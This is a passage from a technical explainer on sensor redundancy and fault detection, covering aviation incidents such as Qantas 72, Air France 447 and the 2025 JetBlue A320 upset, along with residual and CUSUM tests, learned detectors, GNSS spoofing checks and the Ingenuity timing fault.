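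1. **One unit sent spikes.** At 04:40:26 UTC, unit 1 began to send intermittent wrong values. Many of them probably arose because its processor attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, as if it had sent an altitude labelled as an angle. The unit marked its air data as valid, so the receiving computers had no warning.
2. **The computers compared three angles.** In normal operation, they used the average of angles 1 and 2, after checking all three for consistency.
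3. **The filter bridged each spike.** When angle 1 or 2 differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for isolated spikes.
4. **Another spike arrived 1.2 seconds later.** The memorised value had then run out, and the false angle entered the calculation.
5. **The aircraft pitched down.** At 04:42:27, two minutes after the spikes began, the computers ordered the nose down to escape a stall that did not exist.

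The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The aircraft lost 650 feet. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

To illustrate step 4, suppose the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike reached 50. The average of angles 1 and 2 would have been 26 degrees, while the middle of the three values would still have been 2. The aircraft therefore had enough correct data to reject the spike. A fourth unit would not have helped unless Airbus had also changed the algorithm.

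The designers developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of these fully covered frequent spikes from one unit. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340 in which the algorithm had caused a pitch-down. It rated the effect "hazardous" and considered the rate acceptable for an effect of that severity. However, a single event is weak evidence about a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one event per billion flight hours to one per 5 million.

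The fault in the data unit was also rare, with three known cases in over 128 million hours of operation. But two of the three occurred in the same unit, the earlier one in September 2006. Affected units worked normally again after a restart. The ATSB thought a small number of units probably had a hardware weakness. If so, the fleet average is a poor guide to the risk from one of those units. A unit that has once produced an unexplained fault should be trusted less than one that hasn't, even if it passes every test afterwards.

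Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with a faulty data unit. It then redesigned the angle-of-attack algorithm and reviewed how the computers processed other data from the units. The unit's manufacturer improved its built-in tests, which had not covered this kind of error. The manufacturer could do little to prevent the fault because nobody found out exactly how it arose.

ATSB investigators considered software bugs, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near Learmonth, and found each an unlikely cause. They had too little evidence to tell whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip in the unit. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, wrongly reports that they judged a particle strike extremely unlikely.

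### Independent failures and shared causes

In the Qantas accident only one unit failed. A vote among three copies can also go wrong when two of them fail, and the probability of that depends heavily on whether the failures are independent.

Suppose each of three copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, a particular pair fails in the same hour with probability (1/10,000)², or 1 in 100 million. Three copies form three pairs, so two of the three fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours.

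If 1% of each copy's failures are common-cause failures, which disable all the copies at once, they add 1% of 1/10,000, or 1 in a million, per hour. This is about 33 times the probability of two independent failures. The table gives the same calculation for two, three and four copies, in events per billion hours.

| Copies | What defeats the comparison | Independent failures only | With 1% shared causes |
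|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both fail | 10 | About 1,010 |
| 3 | Two fail | 30 | About 1,030 |
| 4 | Three fail | 0.004 | About 1,000 |

A fourth copy makes independent failures almost irrelevant but lowers the total by only 3%. With three copies, the designers would have to reduce the shared portion from 1% to 0.03% to make shared causes no more likely than independent failures. That target is demanding, since the scoring method in IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial control systems, estimates the shared portion for sensors at 1% to 10%.

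The factor of 33 also holds only if every hour begins with three working copies. Over a ten-hour flight with no repairs, each copy has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Two of the three fail independently on about 3 flights in a million, while the shared cause occurs on 10 in a million, so the ratio falls to about 3. A hidden fault that lasts for months lowers it further. Regular checks therefore protect against independent failures but do little about a shared cause that appears suddenly.

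### Air France Flight 447

Ice can be such a cause. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying over the Atlantic at the top of a cloud layer when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the standby display followed moments later. The aircraft had three airspeed sources, but all three relied on the same kind of probe in the same air.

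The comparison between them worked in one respect. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the air data, as its designers had intended, and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust. It also switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The delay between the displays suggests that the computers could detect the problem because the probes did not ice up in exactly the same way at the same moment. If they had, the three speeds might have matched but been wrong, and the computers might have accepted them.

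Detecting the inconsistent airspeed readings did not restore correct ones. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), which quotes the report by the French investigation bureau BEA, describes the inconsistency as temporary. While it lasted, one of the two copilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and it stalled. The captain returned from his rest about 90 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, but the crew did not diagnose the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. Bangalore Aviation reports that the BEA thought the crew had probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed sources.

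According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, authorities already knew that the probes could ice up but had not required their replacement. A hazard list could therefore have included icing as a single event that removes all three airspeed readings. Listing each probe's failure separately would have made the risk look much smaller, because the other two probes would have appeared to provide backup.

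The proportion of failures that affect several redundant sensors at once depends on conditions, which a fixed figure such as 1% doesn't reflect. Averaged over all flights, this proportion may be small for probes, but inside a cloud of ice crystals, if one probe ices up, the others probably will too. Engineers therefore need to estimate the proportion for the worst conditions in which the system will operate, as well as for an average hour.

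### Different sensors instead of more copies

Different sensor types help because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. If three different sensors measure the same quantity, each is as reliable as the sensors in the table, and only 0.1% of their failures share a cause, the total falls about eightfold, from about 1,030 to 130 events per billion hours. Adding a fourth identical sensor instead reduces the total by 3%.

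Software can estimate an aircraft's airspeed without using the airspeed probes, by combining ground speed from a satellite receiver with forecast wind and air density. Suppose this estimate is 275 knots with a standard deviation of 30 knots. It is too rough to replace a working probe, but a displayed speed of 60 knots would be about seven standard deviations away from it. The estimate could therefore reveal the error even if three iced probes agreed with each other.

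Adding one different sensor is not enough if the software still takes a simple vote. In a set of two pitot probes and one satellite-based estimate, ice can block both probes, and if they report similar speeds, they outvote the estimate. The rate of shared failures therefore stays at about 1,000 per billion hours. The software has to treat agreement between two sensors that share a weakness as weaker evidence than agreement between two that don't.

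The shuttle bus has the same difficulty in fog. If its camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian and its radar detects one, a majority vote will wrongly classify the road as clear. The camera and lidar can fail together, even though they are different sensors, because fog affects both visible light and the lidar's laser light. A better rule would give the radar more weight when visibility is poor, or slow the shuttle whenever any sensor reports an obstacle. Different types of sensors can also disagree when nothing is wrong, because they differ in range, delay and field of view, so a cautious rule leads to more false alarms. These disagreements and false alarms, along with the price of the hardware, are part of the dispute over cars that drive with cameras alone.

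Diversity is harder to achieve in software. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave one specification to 27 programmers and ran their programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Comparing separately written programs can still catch many errors, but engineers can't multiply the programs' failure probabilities as they would for independent hardware faults.

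### When a particle flips a bit

Computers also need redundancy against faults in their own hardware. A high-energy particle, often a neutron produced by cosmic rays in the atmosphere, can strike a chip and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It does no lasting damage, but it can change a number by a little or a lot. The number 5 in eight bits is 00000101. If the last bit flips, it becomes 4, and if the first bit flips, it becomes 133.

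*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes several layers of protection. Many airliner computers have memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, but this does not cover the processor's registers and caches. The main protection is to have several computers make the same calculation. With three computers, an upset in one leaves two correct results, and a voter picks those.

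Software can add another layer of redundancy. For the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software restored it from the others. The inverted copy also helps detect a fault that writes the same value to all three places, because it would no longer be the inverse of the other two.

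During a solar storm in November 2025, radiation at flight altitude briefly reached nearly ten times the normal level, and upsets could reach about 60 an hour per gigabyte of memory, according to SIDC. Suppose the normal rate is a tenth of that and a flight computer has one megabyte of memory. It would then have an upset about once every 170 hours. With two such computers in each of 3,000 airborne aircraft, the fleet would have about 36 upsets an hour. Real rates vary with the chip, but the estimate supports Daniels's suspicion that upsets are fairly common and that most designs tolerate them.

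An extreme storm would be more serious. *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* (Thompson, 2026) describes a University of Surrey study in which upsets rise from a handful an hour to thousands. Each particle still strikes at random, so upsets in different computers remain independent within the storm, but all the computers become more likely to fail. If the hourly chance of a harmful upset in each computer rises a thousandfold, for example from 1 in a million to 1 in a thousand, the chance that two of three suffer one in the same hour rises a millionfold, from 3 in a trillion to 3 in a million. A storm can therefore weaken a voting system badly without disabling all its computers at once.

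### The A320 upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when it pitched down without a command from the crew and lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details are from the NTSB's account, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site.

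The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes* quotes a maintenance report in which JetBlue used flight recorder data to identify ELAC 2 as the cause of the aircraft's descent. The autopilot stayed on throughout and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. The airline replaced the computer.

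Four weeks later, Airbus announced that its analysis of the event had shown that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data (Airbus, 2025). According to its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the weakness affected only one type of the computer, ELAC B, running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were unaffected. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

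Airlines had to return both computers to version L103+ before the next flight. The precaution covered about 6,000 jets (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft of these models registered in the United States might need the change, at three hours of work each. On 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for the change, according to SIDC.

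The aircraft pitched down, and the evidence points to a malfunction in one ELAC. Airbus also found a weakness in the combination of ELAC B and L104, but it is less certain that this weakness contributed to the pitch-down. The NTSB lists the software design as a possible contributing factor, and its investigation was still open in May 2026, according to Daniels. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued in July, also calls the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install later ELACs as well as L103+.

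According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and ruled out all of them except a radiation upset, in which a particle flips a bit. This is reasonable evidence, but the real cause could be one that Airbus didn't test. There may never be direct proof, because a flipped bit usually disappears when the computer restarts or overwrites the data.

Sources disagree about whether the Sun caused the incident. Airbus referred to solar radiation, and ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the UN aviation agency's Asia-Pacific office, reports that solar radiation was elevated at the time. Belgium's SIDC points out that no burst of solar protons was under way that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the Sun more likely. SIDC's account is more convincing because it refers to a specific record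 of solar activity, while the ICAO paper gives no measurement. The November storm can't have been the cause, since it came almost two weeks after the flight.

Airlines could reroute or delay flights when warned of a solar storm, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, so the computer has to tolerate them on every flight. Solar storm warnings are also unreliable, according to Thompson, because current proton-based alerts produce about ten false alarms for each genuine one.

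BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* adds that the pitch-down probably happened during a switchover from one flight-control computer (ELAC) to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports on a lawsuit that alleges JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers. The passengers' lawyers also point out that the BEA notice does not mention radiation. This is weak evidence against radiation, because the notice contains only preliminary data and gives no cause for the switchover. A particle could have corrupted one computer and triggered the switch. If the switchover added to the pitch-down, part of the problem lay in the redundancy itself, since a backup helps only if it can take over smoothly.

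Two engineers have offered guesses about how the new software could have made the computer more sensitive to particles. Daniels suspects that L104 contained a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not store several copies of the function's critical data. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggests that the new program might take an action under a condition that a corrupted value could falsely satisfy. He also suggests that the hardware may have differed, but Airbus's alert makes that less likely, because some aircraft needed only a software upload.

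According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight. Returning to L103+ therefore presumably removed some of that protection, at least until Airbus could provide it in another version. The change also had to cover both ELACs in each affected aircraft, because both ran the same program and a second computer does not protect against a design error it shares with the first.

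## Checking a sensor against a prediction

A machine can check a sensor without carrying a second copy of it. Software can use the machine's position and motion from a moment ago to predict what the sensor should report now. A reading far from the prediction suggests something is wrong. Engineers call this analytical redundancy, and it adds computing work but no weight or wiring.

### A model of motion as a spare sensor

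The model can be simple. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring streams of sensor data, uses little more than the assumption that a quantity stays near its last value and a limit on how fast it can change. That is enough to catch large errors. For example, if an aircraft can't climb faster than 30 m/s, an altimeter reading that rises by 300 m in a tenth of a second must be wrong. A model that also includes speed, thrust and control inputs makes more precise predictions and can catch smaller errors.

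A prediction can also settle a disagreement between two sensors. For example, if one angle-of-attack sensor reads 26 degrees and the other reads 5, even a rough estimate of 6 degrees, based on the aircraft's speed, weight and rate of climb, is strong evidence for the reading of 5.

The prediction itself can be wrong. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), who present 1,396 logs from real drone flights in *UAV-SEAD*, point out that models of small drones are often incomplete and leave out disturbances. A prediction also starts from the last state estimate, which usually includes earlier readings from the same sensor, so a bad sensor can gradually corrupt the prediction it is checked against.

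### The residual test

A residual is suspicious when it is large relative to the normal error. In the altitude example, the Kalman filter predicted 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 20 m, and the altimeter's standard deviation was 10 m. The test has three steps.

1. Add the variances of the prediction and the sensor to get S, the variance that the residual should have if both are working as described. Here S = 20² + 10² = 500, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 m.
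2. Square the residual and divide it by S.
3. Flag the reading if the result exceeds a threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, only 1% of readings from a healthy sensor score above 6.63, so engineers call this the 99% threshold.

The good reading of 1,030 m had a residual of 30 m, so it scores 30²/500 = 1.8 and passes. The biased reading of 1,130 m had a residual of 130 m, so it scores 130²/500 = 33.8 and the test flags it. The filter can then ignore the reading and keep its prediction of 1,000 m instead of moving to 1,104 m. For a sensor that measures several quantities at once, S becomes a matrix and the threshold rises with the number of quantities.

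Ignoring readings works only for a short time. With no new reading to correct it, the prediction becomes less certain, so S grows and the test becomes easier to pass. In the altitude example, uncertainty about the aircraft's motion adds 320 to the prediction's variance from one reading to the next. If the residual stays at 130 m, the second biased reading scores 20.6, the third 14.8 and the seventh 7.0. The eighth scores 6.2 and passes. By then the prediction is so uncertain that the filter gives the altimeter a weight of 0.96, and the estimate jumps by about 125 m. The software therefore needs to count rejected readings and decide when to stop using the sensor, though that risks discarding a healthy one.

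The test also depends on the stated variances. If the real variance of the residual is twice S, a 99% threshold flags about 7% of healthy readings instead of 1%. If S is too large, the test misses real faults. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that sensor variances change over time and between units, and that manufacturers often publish only averages or nothing. Lanegger and colleagues describe engineers who enlarge the variances until a robot behaves well. This also makes the robot's residual test less sensitive.

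### False alarms and delay

At ten checks a second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 360 false alarms an hour. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more faults undetected. The table gives the trade-off for the altimeter at ten checks a second, where the fault is a sudden bias of 100 m.

| Threshold | Healthy readings flagged | False alarms per hour | Chance of flagging the first biased reading |
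|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 | 5% | 1,800 | 99% |
| 6.63 | 1% | 360 | 97% |
| 10.83 | 0.1% | 36 | 88% |
| 15.14 | 0.01% | 3.6 | 72% |

The first biased reading is the easiest to detect. If it passes the check, the filter absorbs most of the bias into its estimate, and the chance of flagging the next reading at the 99% threshold falls from 97% to about 5%.

Engineers can also require several flagged readings in a row before raising an alarm. If errors are independent, requiring three reduces false alarms to 36,000 × 0.01³, or about 0.04 an hour, which is roughly one a day. But errors often are not independent, since vibration, a gust or a patch of poor reception can affect many consecutive readings. If half of all flagged readings are followed by another one, for example, runs of three or more occur about 45 times an hour, over a thousand times as often as they would with independent errors.

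The rule also delays detection by two readings, or 0.2 seconds here. If the filter kept using the altimeter during that time, its estimate would shift toward the biased readings, and three flagged readings in a row would probably never occur. A safer design ignores each flagged reading immediately but declares the sensor failed only after the third in a row.

How long a machine can wait before acting on a mismatch between sensor and prediction depends on how fast it moves. In *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022) compared a wheeled robot's position estimated from its wheel rotations with its position estimated from all its sensors. The two estimates drift apart when the robot is stuck and its wheels keep spinning. Failure became more likely once the gap had been changing for four to five seconds. An aircraft has less time than that if a false sensor reading is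 pushing it into a dive.

A rule that needs consecutive alarms can also miss a fault that comes and goes. In simulations of a spacecraft estimating its orientation, *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) found that a single-reading test caught short spikes but did poorly on intermittent dropouts. A test over a window of recent readings caught the lasting faults. Many systems run both kinds of test.

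### Slow drift and the cumulative sum

A single-reading test misses slow drift because the filter's estimate drifts with the sensor. Suppose the altimeter drifts upwards by 0.1 m with each reading and the filter gives it a weight of 0.8, as before. The estimate rises with the altimeter, so the drift adds only about 0.125 m to each residual, while ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 22 m. After 1,000 readings the estimated altitude is about 100 m too high, but the drift has had almost no effect on any score. Kabaoglu and Sariel cite drift and stuck values as two particularly challenging types of sensor fault.

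The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small disagreements in the same direction.

1. Start a running total C at zero.
2. For each reading, divide the residual by √S to get z, the residual in standard deviations.
3. Add z − k to C. The allowance k makes C fall when the sensor is healthy, and engineers often set it to half the smallest offset they want to detect.
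4. If C is negative, set it back to zero.
5. If C exceeds a limit h, raise an alarm and set C back to zero.

A second total, which uses −z instead of z, detects errors in the other direction. In this illustrative run, k is 0.5, h is 4 and an offset begins at the third reading.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
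| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The eighth reading raises the alarm. The single-reading test flags none of them, because the largest score is only 1.9² = 3.6.

CUSUM has the same trade-off between delay and false alarms. At ten checks a second with independent bell-curve noise, a limit of 4 produces a false alarm about every 17 seconds. Raising the limit to 10 reduces that to about one every two hours, but the test then takes about two seconds to detect a steady offset of one standard deviation. The single-reading test would flag about 6% of readings with that offset, which is hard to distinguish from its usual 1%.

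In a simulation of connected cars that estimate each other's motion, *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) reports false-alarm rates below 5% for a test that uses a single reading and below 0.3% for one that accumulates residuals. Such tests may perform worse with real noise. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes CUSUM, a cumulative-sum test, as the quickest test by design but says it may perform worse when the noise does not follow a bell curve.

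Accumulating residuals does not help if the filter has already removed the error from them. In the drifting altimeter example, the drift shifts z by less than 0.01, far below the allowance k, so C keeps returning to zero. Comparing the sensor with a prediction that does not use it avoids this problem. For example, an altitude from satellite navigation would differ from the drifting altimeter's reading by 100 m after 1,000 readings. The test can then detect any drift that grows larger than the reference's own errors.

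### Learned fault detectors

A residual test needs a model of how the machine moves and how its sensors err. Learned detectors instead learn normal and faulty behaviour from recorded or simulated data, so they could help where nobody can write a good model.

In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching*, Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues (2026) compared a neural network with a Kalman filter that also estimated the size of each fault. They simulated a spacecraft that turns using four spinning wheels, and weakened its wheels and sensors in ten combinations. The network learned from 1,000 simulated runs how the spacecraft would move with each fault. It then searched for the combination that best explained the motion in a new run.

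In a test with ten noisy runs of each combination, the results were mixed:

| | Neural network | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 67% | 70% |
| Precision (share of identifications that were right, averaged over the combinations) | 63% | 47% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.67% | 31% |

Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise the network's lower false-alarm rate, 3.67% against 31% for the Kalman filter, but the comparison is doubtful because the two rates were probably calculated differently. The network chose the wrong combination in 33 of 100 runs. Each of the ten combinations was absent from 90 runs, so the average rate of wrongly identifying one is 33/900, or 3.67%, which matches the published figure. On the same measure, the Kalman filter's 30 mistakes would give 3.3%, not 31%. Neither published rate measures how often the detector would raise an alarm on a healthy spacecraft.

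Khushiyant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, tested detectors on 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone, six with healthy propellers, six with 5% damage to a blade and six with 10%. These are propeller faults, not sensor faults, but detecting them also means finding a weak signal in noisy motion data. Each detector was trained on 17 flights and tested on the remaining one, in windows of about 1.3 seconds. The table gives the false alarm rate when each detector is set to catch 80% of the windows from flights with a damaged blade.

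| Detector | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Comparison of statistical models of healthy and damaged flight | 20% |
| Neural network that learns to reproduce healthy data | 42% |
| CUSUM-type score (distance from healthy data) | 55% |
| Neural network for sequences | 71% |

The sequence network did barely better than chance overall, probably because about 800 training windows were too few. The best detector also learned from data, but it had far less to learn because it described each condition by an average and a spread. But its inputs mattered more. Vibration between 80 and 150 Hz, where a damaged blade produces most of its signal, helped raise a standard accuracy measure from about 0.66 to 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5.

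Khushiyant also reports that the best detector caught 93% of windows with 10% damage and 81% of those with 5% damage, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. These results do not match the table, so the 20% figure is safer for planning. When the detector judged each flight by the majority of its windows, it identified all 12 damaged drones and wrongly flagged one of the six healthy ones. A CUSUM run without a reset found the damage after about 21 seconds on average, but eventually raised an alarm on every healthy flight too.

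Neither comparison is a reason to abandon residual tests. A learned detector is most useful as an addition to them where the model is poor and relevant data is plentiful. That data can be hard to get because, according to Kabaoglu and Sariel, hundreds of flights may pass before one natural anomaly occurs.

### Satellite navigation: jamming and spoofing

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, are a common source of errors from outside. Jamming hides the weak satellite signals in noise, and the receiver usually can't calculate its position. Spoofing imitates the signals and makes the receiver calculate a false position. A careful spoofer starts with signals that match the real ones and then shifts the position slowly. Every reading looks plausible, so the filter absorbs the error as it does the altimeter's drift.

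Estimates of how often interference happens vary with what people count. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO counted 36,253 cases of interference between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. That would be about 1.3% of a month's flights at 2025 traffic levels, when airlines made 38.7 million flights, according to *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a presentation by Careen, an official of the airline association IATA. Rates differ widely by region. BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reports hundreds of cases in Latvian airspace alone.

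More accurate figures would require better monitoring. In *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), the US Government Accountability Office found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all such radio threats in real time. Aircraft can collect some of the evidence themselves. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that logs the symptoms of interference and where the aircraft was when they occurred.

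Jamming is easier to notice but can still be dangerous. On 14 May 2026, a Beechcraft King Air C90 air ambulance struck a mountain ridge in New Mexico on a moonless night, during an instrument approach to Ruidoso. All four people on board died. According to AIN (2026), which cites the NTSB's preliminary report, the military was jamming GPS in the area, and the crew's briefing had included a warning about it. The crew reported losing GPS, and air traffic controllers asked the military to stop the jamming.

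The US Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says only that the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation. That wording is appropriate because a preliminary report does not determine the cause. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), some military tests in the region involve spoofing, and the Army placed jammers around the test range to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civilian aircraft. Losing a position is usually safer than receiving a false one, but only if the aircraft has another way to navigate.

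### Cross-checks against spoofing

**Comparing satellites with each other.** A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and its clock error. With a fifth, it can test whether all the measured distances fit one position, and with a sixth it can usually identify a single bad satellite. This check, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), is a residual test inside the receiver. It works well when one satellite is faulty. Spoofing, however, is a common-cause failure, as described in the previous section. A spoofer that imitates all the satellites consistently can pass the test because every distance fits the same false position.

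Spoofed GNSS signals may be unusually strong, or may all come from one direction instead of from across the sky. They may also make the receiver's clock appear to drift faster than its hardware could. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) cites detection methods that use signal quality, clock drift and the consistency of velocities.

Slow attacks are also harder for these checks to detect. Mobile phone networks take their timing from satellites, and *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that gradually shift that timing. Over five minutes, the detector caught more than 95% of attacks that shifted the time by at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second, with false alarms below 1%. It missed most attacks at 0.1 nanoseconds per second, which shift the time by only 30 nanoseconds in five minutes. A radio signal travels about 9 m in 30 nanoseconds,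 so that error can matter for a car even if a phone network tolerates it.

An aircraft can check its satellite-derived position against an inertial unit, which measures motion without any outside signal and so can't be spoofed directly. The best units on airliners drift by up to about one nautical mile (1.85 km) an hour. Suppose a spoofer shifts the satellite-derived position by 5 m/s. After ten minutes that position is wrong by 3 km, while the inertial position has drifted by only about 300 m, so the gap is obvious. If the spoofer shifts it by only 0.2 m/s, the error after an hour is 720 m, which the inertial unit's own drift could explain. The check therefore limits, but does not eliminate, the error an attacker can introduce unnoticed.

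The comparison works only if the inertial position stays independent of the satellite data. Many filters use satellite positions to correct the inertial sensors' biases, so a slow attack can corrupt both the satellite and inertial positions. The filter may treat the false movement as a change in bias, much as RoVIO did with the disturbance in the drone experiment. A system that might face spoofing should also maintain an inertial position that satellite data never corrects.

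Cars need a tighter check, because a two-metre error can put them in the wrong lane and their inertial units are much less accurate. They can also compare satellite positions with wheel speed, steering angle, maps and lane markings. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how far the car moved between two satellite positions and subtract the movement that its onboard sensors measured. They then feed a neural network ten consecutive readings of this residual, its rate of change, and how fast that rate is changing.

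On held-out drives from the main dataset, the network missed 4.3% of the spoofed readings and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the normal ones. At a different location, where trees partly blocked the sky, it missed fewer than 0.1%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 12.6%. Four more conventional networks had similar false-alarm rates there, between 9% and 13%.

At the new location, the network's scores still separated spoofed from normal readings almost perfectly, so most of the false alarms came from a threshold that no longer fit. A developer might fix that by resetting the threshold using data from normal drives in the new area. However, the normal and spoofed readings there came from separate recording sessions, so the network may have told them apart partly by other differences between the sessions.

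### A wrong timestamp on Mars

A filter can also accept bad data when every sensor is working. On 22 May 2021, NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity was on its sixth flight, 10 m above the ground and moving at 4 m/s, when it began to swing back and forth. Its chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains the cause in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

Ingenuity estimated its motion with an inertial unit and corrected the drift with a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software read the timestamp, predicted where rocks and ripples in the sand should appear at that moment, and compared the prediction with the picture. It treated the difference as an error in its estimates of position, speed and tilt, and corrected them.

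About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in image delivery lost one image, and every later image arrived with a wrong timestamp. Losing one image in 30 would have mattered little by itself. The images and the inertial unit were accurate. The fault was in the data path between the camera and the filter, so it was an endogenous error.

If the timestamps were wrong by one frame, or 1/30 of a second, for example, a helicopter flying at 4 m/s would have moved 13 cm. The software would find the ground features 13 cm from where it expected them and correct an error that did not exist. The false error changed as the helicopter sped up, slowed or tilted. The control system, which adjusted the rotors 500 times a second, responded to the apparent motion by tilting the helicopter. The tilt moved the features across the image and produced another false error. As this cycle repeated, the helicopter rolled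 and pitched by more than 20 degrees.

NASA gives several reasons why Ingenuity still landed safely, within about 5 m of its target. Its designers had given the control system a wide stability margin, so it could tolerate substantial errors, including timing errors. The rotors, motors and power supply could also handle the large, rapid corrections. And by design, the software stopped using camera images during the final part of the descent, to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground. Without the mistimed images, the helicopter stopped swinging and levelled out.

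Flying without the camera is safe only briefly. In Martian gravity, a constant tilt error of 0.1 degree would shift the position estimate by about 8 cm in 5 seconds and about 12 m in a minute. A residual test that rejected every image from the 54th second onwards would therefore have stopped the false corrections but left the helicopter to drift for the rest of the flight. Checking the timing directly would probably have been better. For example, if the camera had numbered its images, the software could have detected the missing number and corrected the timestamps that followed.

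## Deciding whether the sensor has failed or the world has changed

A large residual shows that a prediction and a reading disagree. The sensor may have produced a bad reading, or the machine's situation may have changed in a way the prediction did not account for. Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work*, points out that a filter should ignore a bad reading as far as possible but follow a real change as fast as possible. A single suspicious reading is not enough to tell which has happened.

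Suppose a lander's predicted altitude is 2,000 m, and its laser rangefinder reads 5,000 m. An ordinary Kalman filter that gives the reading a weight of 0.8 moves the estimate to 4,400 m, whatever caused the difference. Ruckdeschel describes two modified filters. One limits how far a single reading can move the estimate, so with a limit of 50 m it gives 2,050 m. The other limits how much of the difference it treats as sensor error, so with the same limit it gives 4,950 m.

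Either filter can cause a crash if it is used in the wrong case. If the filter follows a false reading, it overestimates the lander's height by 3 km, and the lander brakes too late. If it ignores a true reading, the lander finishes braking 3 km too high.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1

On 26 April 2023, Japan time, a lander built by the Tokyo company ispace tried to land in Atlas Crater on the Moon. ispace (2023) published its analysis a month later, and SpaceNews reported further details from the company's briefing.

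1. **The descent began normally.** The lander started down from about 100 km at 00:40. It tracked its altitude with an inertial unit and a laser rangefinder, and the two had come to agree.
2. **The ground dropped away.** As the lander crossed the crater's rim, the rangefinder correctly showed its height above the ground jumping by about 3 km. The lander had not climbed, so its inertial unit had no sudden movement to measure.
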